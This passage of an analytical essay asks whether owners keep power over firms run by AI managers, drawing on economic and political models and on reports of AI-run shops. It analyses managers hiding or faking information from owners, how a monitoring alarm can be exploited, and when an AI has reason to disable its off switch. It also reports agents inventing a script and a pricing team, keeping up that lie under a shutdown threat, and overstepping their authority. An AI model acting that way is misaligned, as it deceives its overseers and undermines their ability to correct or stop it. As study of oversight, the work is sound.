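- She must be able to set goals and to re-set them when circumstances or her wishes change.
- The system she relies on must run a working loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes.
- The system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which they call requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts must fit hers closely enough.

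In version A the owner has all four, though the managers do the sensing, deciding and intervening. In version B the goals fit badly because the managers pursue profit, which is a proxy for what the owner wants. Chin and colleagues illustrate this failure with a delivery company that pays its drivers a bonus for each parcel delivered, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can therefore scan the barcode, keep the parcel and still earn the bonus. The managers in version B are more honest than that driver, but profit is a proxy in the same way as the scan.

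Chin and colleagues also distinguish controlling a particular goal from being in control generally. The owner in version B has a system that reliably produces profit, so she controls that goal in their sense. But she can't reliably give the system a different goal, so she isn't in control generally. In version C the managers may sense, decide and intervene superbly, with a fleet that can cope with any snowstorm, but their goal is tonnage.

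Even in version A, the managers can follow the owner's will only on questions about which she has one. She cares about the hill deliveries, but she has never considered whether the company should buy the only petrol station in the valley, and she doesn't know that the question has come up. The managers can guess, perhaps well, what she would want if she thought about it. But several answers might be consistent with everything she has ever wanted, and then the managers choose. Chin and colleagues warn that an organisation can lose the ability to set its own goals by letting AI systems formulate them, and that its stated aims may move away from its real values without any single decision being clearly wrong. They suggest using AI to set low-level goals, which people can check, and leaving high-level ones to the organisation's usual procedures. The owner in version A follows neither part of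 that advice. The managers can still serve the wants she has, but she can't form wants about most of what they do because she doesn't know about it.

### Doctors, lawyers and faithful managers

Power doesn't require understanding, since people can gain it by hiring experts whose work they don't understand. A woman with appendicitis can't take out her own appendix, but with a surgeon's help she can have it out by the evening. Few patients understand what their surgeon does, and few clients could draft their own contracts, but hardly anyone concludes that they are powerless. The defender of the reductive reading can fairly say that the freight company's owner has simply hired better experts than most people can.

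Chin and colleagues support part of this reply. In one of their examples, a delivery company lets each driver decide how to drive the truck and deliver the packages, yet it can reliably get its parcels delivered on time. In another, a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling every sheep. Someone can therefore control a result without controlling the details. If the owner cares about whether the shops get their goods, she does not need to know why the managers chose the north road on Tuesday.

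So not understanding the decisions doesn't by itself deprive the owner of power. But the comparison with an expert works only if the expert is faithful. Nobody would say that a lawyer extended his client's power if he was secretly still following a previous client's instructions, and the managers in version C are in roughly that position. Version B corresponds to a lawyer who wins as much money as possible for a client who mainly wanted an apology. The client is equally ignorant of the law in all these cases, so her power must depend on something about the lawyer.

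People can also find out whether an expert is faithful without learning the expert's trade. A patient can get a second opinion, look up the surgeon's record or notice that the pain has gone. Licensing boards and courts do some of the checking for her. She also knows a good deal about what people tend to want, which helps her guess when a surgeon might recommend an unnecessary operation. According to a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that Chin and colleagues use, a good regulator of something needs a good model of it. If the owner leaves the lorries to her managers and tries to regulate only the managers, she needs a model of them rather than of the roads. A patient has a rough model of her surgeon, but the owner may have no comparable model of her managers. A second opinion from another AI system might help her, though less so if both systems came from the same supplier and shared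 the same faults.

AI managers could be more faithful than human professionals, since they need no fees and might have no interests of their own. But the two differ in how easily a person who doesn't understand the work can tell whether they are faithful.

In version A, the owner does have power over the hill route, even though she has never given an order about it. What happens matches what she wants, and would still match if she wanted something else. She has this power through the managers, but she may have very little power over them. Dowding, as Lukes and Haglund quote him, defines outcome power as the ability to bring about outcomes and social power as the ability deliberately to change other actors' incentives. A patient under anaesthetic has outcome power but, for the moment, no social power. If the surgeon changed his mind halfway through, she could do nothing about it. The owner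 may be equally unable to respond if her managers changed their minds, and she may not know this.

In version B she has some power over the route, but it depends on her finding out about the closure and complaining. Her rising income should not count as part of that power, because she would receive it regardless of what she wanted. In version C she has no power over the route by any means she knows of, except what she can achieve through the reserve power to stop the managers, replace them or sell the company.

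### Deciding less and gaining more

An owner might object that she never wanted to decide where lorries go. She wanted the company to serve her interests, and if managers who understand the business can achieve that, she has good reason to let them decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this choice mathematically. Their model is about human hierarchies, such as a board and its executives, but it fits the freight company fairly well. In its basic form, the agent doesn't respond to money at all, which is a more natural assumption about software than about a division manager.

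A principal (here, the owner) has formal authority over which project to carry out. An agent (here, the managers) looks into the possible projects on her behalf. Some of them are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. In the simplest version of the model, two projects are worth considering. One of these gives the owner a benefit B and the other gives her nothing. Likewise, one of them gives the managers what they want and the other does not. The chance that the same project is best for both is a. The decision then goes as follows:

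1. With probability E, the owner learns what each project would bring. She chooses the one she prefers, whatever the managers recommend.
2. If she learns nothing, the managers may still have found out, which they do with probability e. They propose the project they prefer. The owner approves it, because it might be the one she wants and she has no better way to choose.
3. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

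The managers therefore have real authority with probability (1 − E)e. The owner still has the formal right to refuse in those cases, but it would be foolish to use it. Leaving out the cost of the effort that each side puts into learning, what she can expect is:

B[E + (1 − E)ea]

Suppose a = 0.9. If the owner knows the business well and has mediocre managers, so that E = 0.6 and e = 0.5, she decides 60 per cent of the time and expects B × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.78B. If AI managers then take over, and they nearly always know what each project would bring while she hardly ever does, so that E = 0.02 and e = 0.99, she decides only 2 per cent of the time but expects more: B × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.89B.

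These numbers are illustrative, because in the full model E and e depend on how much effort each side chooses to make. The table adds two cases in which equally capable managers want less of what the owner wants. Its last column shows how much better off she is with the right to overrule the managers than if they could choose freely.

| Managers | a | Owner decides | Managers decide | Owner expects | Value of her right to overrule |
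|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, well aligned with her | 0.9 | 60% | 20% | 0.78B | 0.030B |
| Capable, well aligned with her | 0.9 | 2% | 97% | 0.89B | 0.002B |
| Capable, partly aligned with her | 0.5 | 2% | 97% | 0.51B | 0.010B |
| Capable, badly aligned with her | 0.1 | 2% | 97% | 0.12B | 0.018B |

The last column is what the owner expects when she has formal authority minus what she would expect if the managers had it, which is B[ea + (1 − e)E]. With E and e held fixed, the difference is Ee(1 − a)B. As Aghion and Tirole explain, who has formal authority matters only when both sides know what the projects would bring. If the owner knows nothing, she approves the managers' choice anyway, and if the managers know nothing, they willingly take her suggestion. So for an owner who learns the facts 2 per cent of the time, the legal right to choose is worth at most 2 per cent of B, however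 badly the managers behave.

The three capable sets of managers also decide equally often. Measuring real authority by counting who decides would therefore make the owner appear equally weak whether or not her managers served her. Her returns would differ greatly, but that difference comes entirely from *a*, which is a fact about the managers. Neither number alone describes her position in version A, where she makes almost none of the decisions but almost everything is as she wants it.

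Whether the owner benefits from handing over decisions also depends on a. With the figures above, she does better under the capable managers than she did under the mediocre, well-aligned ones if a is above about 0.78. Below that, she would have done better to keep the old managers and go on deciding most things herself. An owner who could not estimate a would not be able to tell whether handing over had made her better or worse off.

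### Why owners stop checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, even a principal who isn't lazy checks less when the agent works harder and shares more of her aims, because she then gains less from checking. They also describe pressures that would be severe in an AI-run firm. A principal responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing many projects that she would have rejected if she had looked into them. Urgency has a similar effect, because waiting to investigate gives up some of the project's returns. If the freight company quotes thousands of prices an hour, each valid for only minutes, the owner can't look into any particular quote before it lapses.

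Adding more owners usually makes this worse. When several partners share the returns, each gains only a fraction of what her checking is worth and can hope that another will do it. Aghion and Tirole find that agents then tend to get more real authority, though the opposite can happen when the effort of checking rises steeply the more of it one person does. Most of the 101 shareholders in the last section would have little reason to find out what they were voting on, which adds to the loss that Coleman's approach identifies.

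Checking may also become harder for owners who are out of practice. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked through problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They went on to solve 57 per cent of the fraction problems in the test, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had the assistant. Solving fractions is very different from managing freight, and a short experiment is weak evidence of what happens over years. But if an owner who used to run the company herself loses her skill in a similar way, her E will fall further than she chose.

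In Aghion and Tirole's theory, one of the main benefits of delegation is that agents work harder to find good projects when they expect the principal to overrule them less often. AI managers, unlike human ones, may not need this encouragement. If so, the owner gains less by promising not to interfere, and the case for letting AI managers decide depends on how much more they know than the owner.

### When the managers control what she knows

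Aghion and Tirole built their model to study a trade-off between control and initiative, and it leaves out some things that matter a great deal here. It counts the hill towns only so far as the owner cares about them. The chance of agreement, a, stays fixed while the parties decide, so the managers' aims can't drift. The model also assumes that an owner who learns the facts can always get her preferred project carried out, but nobody has yet shown that the managers in version C would carry it out.

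The most serious omission is managers who hide or shape information. Aghion and Tirole partly address this in one extension, where the managers know something that would make the owner's own investigation easier and can decide whether to tell her. If the owner learns the facts, she picks her own favourite option, which is also the managers' favourite with probability a. If she stays ignorant, she approves whatever they propose, so they get their favourite whenever they have found it, which happens with probability e. In the simplest version of the model, they therefore tell her only if a is greater than e.

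The mediocre managers above (a = 0.9, e = 0.5) gain by keeping her informed, while the capable ones (e = 0.99) do better if she is uninformed. Although the capable managers' aims agree with hers just as often, they are so good at finding what they want that her involvement would only hinder them. Managers that wanted only what she wanted would have a = 1 and would never have a motive to keep her uninformed. But a small difference in aims would give very capable managers that motive, if they care about getting their own way as the agents in the model do.

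Aghion and Tirole suggest a partial remedy in a footnote. If some projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove what a project would do, the principal can refuse to approve any project until the agent proves that it would not harm her. Her formal authority is then useful even though she knows nothing herself. The owner could, for instance, insist that no route closes until the managers have shown her what would happen to the shops. The remedy works only if she, or someone working for her, can verify the evidence.

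The argument fails if the managers can fake the evidence. In the basic theory, managers can withhold information but not falsify it, and an owner who learns the facts learns them perfectly. If the managers write the reports, she may mistake what they chose to show her for the facts. She might then read the accounts, overrule a proposal and pick another project, which would count as real authority in the model even if the managers had arranged the figures so that she would pick that project. Suppose the managers had done this in half of the cases she decided in the first example, where she decided 60 per cent of the time. Her real authority would be 30 per cent, and she could not tell from her own experience which decisions the managers had arranged.

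An honest manager can mislead her too. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that reviews its routes using only data from people who use its timetable app, and so cuts services that elderly passengers rely on. The freight managers could make the same mistake if the hill shopkeepers ordered by telephone and the software counted only online orders. They would then report in good faith that hardly anyone in the hills wanted deliveries, and the owner might well sign the closure herself.

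## Is being able to stop, replace or sell the firm enough?

An owner who has approved a closure on the basis of misleading figures can still dismiss the managers, sell her shares or shut the company down. The best defence of the reductive reading relies on these rights. Its defender can admit that the owner makes no day-to-day decisions and understands little of what the firm does, and still say that the managers run it only because she lets them. On this view, if she can end the arrangement whenever she likes, she still has the power she delegated.

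### Control held in reserve

This defence has a good precedent in political philosophy. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) holds that one agent controls another's choice to the extent that she can hinder one of the options at will. Her control is active if she hinders the option in advance, or would hinder it if the other agent chose it. It is "virtual or standby" if she doesn't interfere but could if she wanted to. Pettit's example is a bouncer who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at his discretion. People go where they like only because the bouncer lets them, so Pettit concludes that he is ultimately in charge.

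Pettit uses the idea to explain when people are unfree. On his republican view, a person is free only if she is not subject to anyone else's will, even a kind person's. The defender of the reductive reading likens the owner to the doorkeeper. The managers set prices and close routes as they see fit, but each decision goes through because the owner has not stopped it.

Borrowing Pettit's idea is slightly awkward, because he describes control by one agent over another, and premise 2 of the reductive argument denies that the managers are agents. But the idea carries over easily enough to machines. A householder who can switch off her boiler has standby control over it, whether or not the boiler is an agent.

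Reserve power also matters when the managers already serve the owner well. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit imagines a committee that governs a state and always decides on grounds that every citizen accepts as relevant. He argues that the committee still dominates the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide that way. The owner in version A would be in a similar position if she could not stop her managers.

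By contrast, handing over decisions on her own terms doesn't necessarily put her under anyone's will. Pettit supposes you want to curb your habit of expensive weekends abroad, so you give me your passport and tell me to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday evening and I refuse, I exercise power over you, but I don't dominate you, because your instructions limit what I can do. The owner could likewise tell her managers to wait a week before following any order she gives in a temper. She would still control the arrangement if they obeyed her when the week was up.

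So the defender is right that somebody can have power over decisions she never makes. But she has that power only if she is able to intervene, and a formal right to do so isn't enough. A doorkeeper can't control who enters if the door is stuck open, even if he was officially appointed.

### Noticing and judging

To get what she wants by using her reserve power, an owner needs five things:

1. She notices that something is wrong.
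2. She can judge whether it is serious enough to act on.
3. She can act in time and at a cost she can bear.
4. She has a different manager to turn to.
5. Her co-owners, if she has any, agree.

Any of these five can fail while her legal rights stay the same. Even if each one held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about a third of the time. In practice they may well fail together, because managers that hide a problem also make it harder to judge.

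An owner can receive plenty of information and still fail to notice what matters. Chin and colleagues point out that the information reaching the person in control may be distorted, too coarse or too late. The freight company's annual accounts could have all three faults if they gave the profit as a single figure, left out the hill towns and arrived ten months after the last delivery.

Suppose that the owner does better and pays for an alarm, which might be an outside auditor or a second AI system that reads the contracts. In any year there is a 5 per cent chance that the company is acting against her. The alarm catches 60 per cent of such cases, but it also goes off in 10 per cent of the years in which nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 such years, the company would act against her in 50, and the alarm would catch 30 of those. It would also go off in 95 of the 950 sound years. Only 30 of the 125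 alarms would be genuine:

P(company is acting against her, given an alarm) = 30 / 125 = 0.24

Let H be the harm an owner avoids by stopping a company that is acting against her, and L the profit she forgoes by stopping a sound one. After an alarm, stopping is worthwhile if 0.24H is greater than 0.76L, which means H must be more than about 3.2 times L. The company is now nearly five times as likely to be acting against her as it was before the alarm, but it is still about three times as likely to be sound as not, so an owner who does nothing need not be lazy or timid.

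If the alarm stays silent, the chance of trouble falls to about 2.3 per cent, and stopping the company is worthwhile only if H is more than about 43 times L. The alarm should therefore change her decision only when H is between 3.2 and 43 times L. Below that range she should leave the company running even when the alarm sounds, and above it she should stop it without waiting for an alarm.

How much her right to stop is worth depends heavily on the alarm, as the following cases show.

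| What she has to go on | Chance that the company is acting against her | Stopping pays if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm system | 5% | 19L |
| An alarm that catches 60% of cases | 24% | 3.2L |
| The same alarm, after the managers learn to hide most of the evidence, so that it catches 20% | 9.5% | 9.5L |
| Two independent alarms that each catch 60%, both sounding | 65% | 0.5L |

A second alarm helps a great deal if it is independent, but adds little if it shares the first one's faults.

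Managers that knew these figures could also exploit them. With the single working alarm, they could cost the owner up to about 3.2 times L without giving her good reason to stop them, even though she has the right to do so over any amount.

### What stopping costs, and who has to agree

If the owner shuts down the hill towns' only regular carrier because it has dropped one town, the other towns lose their deliveries too. Another carrier might take over the routes, depending on competition between firms, but until one did, using her most drastic right would reduce the deliveries she wanted to protect.

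Using her rights can also become harder over time, even though her shares still carry the same ones. In the company's first year, she might be able to rehire the old dispatchers and run the lorries by hand for a month. Ten years later, the dispatchers have retired, the bank has lent money relying on the managers' contracts, and nobody can plan a route without the software.

The owner's control also depends on how quickly she can act. Chin and colleagues include reaction time and reach in the capacity that control requires, and they note that an intervention can fail because it comes at the wrong moment. If the owner needs two weeks to dismiss the managers and they need a second to sign a ten-year contract, she may dismiss them and still have to honour the contract.

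An owner who would lose too much by stopping her company might come to feel that she never wanted to stop it anyway. Pettit recounts Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom meant only that nothing blocked what you preferred, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. By the same reasoning, an owner doesn't gain the ability to close her company by losing the wish to do so.

All this is harder when a firm has several owners. Chin and colleagues treat a group that can't come together to choose its goals as having lost the ability to set any. Suppose that each of the 101 shareholders in the earlier example independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that the managers are acting against them, and votes to dismiss them only if she notices. If a simple majority is enough, the motion passes about 98 per cent of the time. If the company's rules require two-thirds, it passes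 only about 8 per cent of the time, although the shareholders know just as much. The 98 per cent figure is also too high if they all read the same misleading report, because then they will mostly notice together or not at all.

Shareholders could dismiss the managers if they voted together, but they may not have power merely because they might do so. Ingham and Lovett (2019) examine a similar issue about citizens. Republicans want to say that the people can control public officials because they might coordinate. Critics reply that if possible coordination is enough to give a group an ability, countless groups will dominate everyone else. Ingham and Lovett think that a different interpretation of domination removes the dilemma. But anyone who credits scattered shareholders with power merely because they might act together has to explain why the hill shopkeepers, who might all refuse the company's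 terms on the same day, don't have it too.

### A veto and a say in the route

Suppose the owner notices the trouble, judges it correctly and can afford to act. She can reject what the managers are doing, but she may not be able to get what she wants instead. Control in Pettit's sense is the ability to hinder an option, which amounts to a veto. A bouncer, for example, can turn away any customer but can't decide who turns up.

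A veto can grow into direction if the owner can use it repeatedly and the alternatives differ. Suppose that each new set of managers has a 5 per cent chance of keeping the hill route, independently of the others. After ten replacements, her chance of having found a set that keeps it is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If all ten behave alike, because they run on the same model or learned the trade from the same records, her chance stays at 5 per cent however often she replaces them. She can then choose which company exists, or whether one exists at all, but not how freight is run. Replacing managers also helps less if the new ones may have the same fault. If the replacements would repeat half of the harm, acting on the alarm would be worthwhile only if the harm without intervention were more than about 6.3 times L, instead of 3.2.

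An owner can sometimes direct a manager without giving an order. A human manager who fears for his job may keep the hill route open because he expects the owner to sack him otherwise. This is probably the strongest part of the defence. Managers in version C might respond to such a threat for their own reasons, since a company that no longer exists can't move any tonnage. If they did, the owner's wants would start to affect where the lorries go, and the company would no longer be a case of version C. But managers that cared about being replaced would also have a reason to conceal the route's closure from her, while managers that didn't care would have no such reason but wouldn't respond to the threat either.

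The owner's ability to stop the freight company does not by itself make the company's power hers, because many others can stop it too. The model supplier can withdraw the software and the bank can call in its loan. On a larger scale, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can sabotage a rival's AI projects fairly easily, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that the threat of this already deters bids for dominance. A foreign government that can destroy a data centre can stop every company that depends on it, but it hardly runs those companies. Unlike these outsiders, the owner has the right to appoint new managers, so her case depends much more on being able to replace them than on being able to stop the company.

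Selling gives her even less influence over the route. The buyer gets her rights, her alarms, her managers and the same difficulty replacing them. As the nephew's inheritance showed, the managers in versions B and C would behave the same under a new owner who left them alone. In version B, the sale might remove the only person who both wants to save the hill route and has a right to complain about its closure. A sale can change things if the buyer is a rival who knows how to repair the software, or if the shopkeepers join together to buy the company. The owner could also use the proceeds to pay another carrier to serve the hills. That would be real power, but it would come from her money, and the old company would carry on as before.

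### Would the managers let her stop them?

An owner's ability to act also depends on whether the AI managers leave the off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) is an early formal model of this problem. In it, a robot can disable its off switch, act at once, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that takes its goal for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The robot has an incentive to keep the switch only if it is uncertain how good the outcome of its action would be and treats the human's choice as evidence about that.

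Suppose the managers are thinking of closing the hill route. They believe there is a 70 per cent chance that closing it would make the owner 10 better off, and a 30 per cent chance that it would make her 20 worse off. If they go ahead without asking, she can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If they leave the decision to her, and she always knows what is good for her, she will allow the closure only when it helps, so she can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. Managers that want what is best for her will therefore let her decide.

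Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p. The expected value of waiting falls to 7 − 13p, which is still better than going ahead if p is below about 46 per cent. But if the managers are 99 per cent sure that closing the route would help her, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, so they do better to override her if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time.

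*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, describes the balance needed between certainty and uncertainty. A robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows her to be irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. In the freight company, this balance might shift over time. As the managers in version A learned more about the owner's wishes, they would have less reason to defer to her, and the mistakes she made out of ignorance would weaken that reason further.

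The game is most reassuring when the managers already aim at what is good for the owner and she understands the decision in front of her. It is cooperative, so the robot already aims at what is good for the human and only has to find out what that is. The managers in version C aim at tonnage instead, and they can't move any if the fleet is stopped. In the 2017 version, the human also knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot does not. But in an AI-run firm, the managers often know what closing the route would do, and the owner has to guess.

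### When the right amounts to power

Reserve power gives the reductive reading its best support in a case like version B, if conditions are favourable. Suppose the owner hears of the closure in time, and another supplier sells managers that will run the hill route at a small loss if asked. She can switch to them within a month for a modest fee. If she keeps the old managers, it is fair to say that the route stays closed because she allows it. She may understand nothing about freight, but she has power over that decision, and the shopkeepers are right to complain to her.

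Even version C can be like this for a time, if an engineer could find the leftover target or other managers would answer to the owner, and if she could discover that she needed them. If nobody can find the target and every replacement has inherited it, she can still close the company. That is a considerable power, and the managers may be unable to counter it. But what matters in the hill towns is the power to decide who gets deliveries, and over that she has only a right to give instructions.

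The title deeds look the same in all these cases, so she can't work out from them which one she is in. She could find out more by replacing the managers on a single route for a month and seeing whether the deliveries change. If they don't, or if the company can't keep running for the month, she has learned something about her power while the damage from finding out is still small.

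## Who decides in the firms that AI agents run today?

The businesses that AI agents run today are tiny compared with the freight company, but their operators have described some of them in detail. The longest record comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts agents in charge of real shops and vending machines to find out how they behave. Humans set the aim of each business and can close it down. Control over the decisions in between varies, and sometimes neither the owner nor the AI has it.

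### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic let an agent nicknamed Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment. *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which called it the "owner" of a vending machine and told it to generate profits. Claudius chose the stock and the prices, decided when to reorder, and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. It relied on Andon Labs' staff to stock the shelves.

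Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. After a joke request for tungsten cubes caught on, it sold them for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

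The discount codes should worry the freight company's owner more than the lost sale, because the agent agreed with a complaint about them and announced a change that didn't last. If she had complained about the hill route and checked the next morning, she would have concluded that her managers did what she wanted.

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. That makes Claudius a little like the managers in version C, whose tonnage target was left over from testing. In both cases, earlier development of the software left a tendency that the owner doesn't want. Unlike the owner in version C, Anthropic had a good idea of where the tendency came from and could do something about it.

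Andon Labs found the same tendency in seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI companies and similar firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The agents made all the business decisions. Their sales totalled just over $14,000, and none made a meaningful profit even though the lab's staff regularly intervened. One agent ran a "happy hour" in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When somebody asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It asked the lab for help and eventually cancelled the orders.

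While the happy hour lasted, the customers had far more influence over prices than the owners or the agent's profit target did. A manager that gives way to whoever is talking to it hands control to outsiders, whom the reductive reading leaves out. The customers lost that control when the agent asked the lab to step in, and the cancelled orders show that the lab's control was more durable.

### What the overseers could see

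Andon Labs' staff could read almost every conversation between the agents and their customers. But even with sales averaging about $2,000 per machine, they could not keep up with everything else the agents produced, including their reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so they used other AI models to look for problems. To save money, the lab showed these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, and in many cases the models could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. The lab also ran longer checks afterwards.

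What they missed mattered because the agents made things up. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon basket and left the last click to a human. When an Andon Labs employee said he didn't think the script existed, the agent gave him its name and a list of its inputs. He then warned that the lab might replace the agent's model or shut it down. This threat got the agent to promise to stop using the script, but the agent still didn't admit that there was none. An owner who relied on such threats could therefore go on believing that she had once had a safeguard when she never did.

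Another agent invented a four-person pricing team, with names, to reassure a customer that prices were fair. According to Andon Labs, almost all the deception it found was meant to please somebody. The company saw no agent refuse to be shut down.

In December, Anthropic published a second report under the same title, *Project Vend* (2025), which describes newer models, better tools and tighter controls. Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a human before a purchase. It also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, whose rules required its approval for every financial decision.

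Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived as chief executive, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved roughly 89 per cent of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was poorly placed to catch Claudius's mistakes. Making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding Cash did.

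The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and it expanded to New York and London. People still had to rescue it now and then:

- The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to employ anyone.
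- After a muddled vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the post. The project's overseers took the position back for Cash.

The first two corrections seem to have come from colleagues who were following the conversation, not from a formal check. Colleagues who understand language models and enjoy finding their mistakes are unusually good auditors. The freight company's customers would have neither the knowledge nor the access. Even at Anthropic, staff grew used to the shop and tested it less, so the company gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* access to Claudius, and they found ways to get free stock out of it.

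### Luna's shop

Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the lab signed a three-year lease and instructed an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. It had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna, which also runs on Claude, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours and hired the staff. Humans did a little more than sign the lease, as one founder told reporters that Luna had struggled with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute.

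Accounts differ on how many decisions Luna makes alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the staff rota, and claims that no human approved any of them first. But an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found that people had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. Both could be partly right. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna's answers describe wide day-to-day freedom, with sign-off from people at Andon Labs for big purchases, policy changes and new opening hours.

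Luna's statements about itself are unreliable, though. In the same interview, it called itself the shop's owner and said that Andon Labs fully owned the shop. It also promised to ring the interviewer back, then had to apologise because it can't make outgoing calls. According to the post in Luna's name, the failure will be Luna's if the store fails, but the money at risk belongs to Andon Labs, and Luna has none of its own.

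One of its stories is more useful because it is unflattering to Luna. Luna kept reordering bottled water until someone at the lab asked it to consider whether the shop needed any, then switched to free tap water. The same person had earlier told Luna to stop deferring so many decisions to the humans. If that account is accurate, Luna's independence came partly from an instruction, which the lab could presumably withdraw.

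### The dismissal

In August, several outlets reported that Luna had become the first AI manager to fire a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy of giving a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had dropped out of its memory and it kept excusing the lateness. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules, and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first suggested a formal warning and later recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

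So humans were heavily involved in the best-known decision by any AI manager. They decided when the question would come up, reminded Luna of the rule and kept the final say. Luna's recommendation may have mattered, since the worker might have kept the job if Luna had settled for the warning, but the lab seems to have held most of the real authority.

The lab also chose the model. When it replayed the case with other leading systems, it found that the most advanced ones would also have recommended dismissal, while weaker ones would have hesitated. An owner could therefore make her firm more lenient by using a weaker model as manager, but switching from one advanced model to another might not change the decision. Reports differ on which model Luna was using. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, as SFist did in April.

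The lab could see what was happening during this delay. Its founders speak of "monitoring every interaction" in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, described the oversight as a way to let the system show what it could do, without steering it in real time. He also thought a human manager would have acted sooner. Andon Labs let the lateness continue, much as the owner in the favourable case of version B leaves the hill route closed but could have it reopened.

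### The clerk and the balance

The clerks also have some control. One of them, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to look for something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still considers it a decent manager, but Ynetnews quotes workers who found the experience "nauseating".

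Much the same happens at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs runs through an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

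Staff like these can quietly correct a bad instruction because they stand between the agent and the customer. The freight company has nobody in that position. If its managers confused two towns, a self-driving lorry would go to the wrong one, and the owner would have to find out some other way. Evidence from a shop with clerks may therefore make AI management look safer than it would be in a firm without them.

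By August, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $61,200, according to Ynetnews. That is a loss of about $7,800 a month over about five months. At that rate, the rest would run out in about eight more months, long before the lease ends. SFGate's reporter found that the shop's revenue was well below the cost of running the AI.

According to SFist, the founders of Andon Labs said they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. They told Luna to make a profit, but their own aim was to learn how an agent would pursue one, and an instructive failure may be worth $40,000 to them. The loss is therefore not a sign that they had lost control, although an outsider who knew only Luna's instructions would conclude that they were getting nothing they wanted.

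### Owners who pay for the credits

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried a different arrangement at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded and staffed with AI agents. He could talk to the agents, but he depended heavily on what they told him about their work, and they made up some of the results they reported. When they used up the prepaid credits they ran on, he shut them down.

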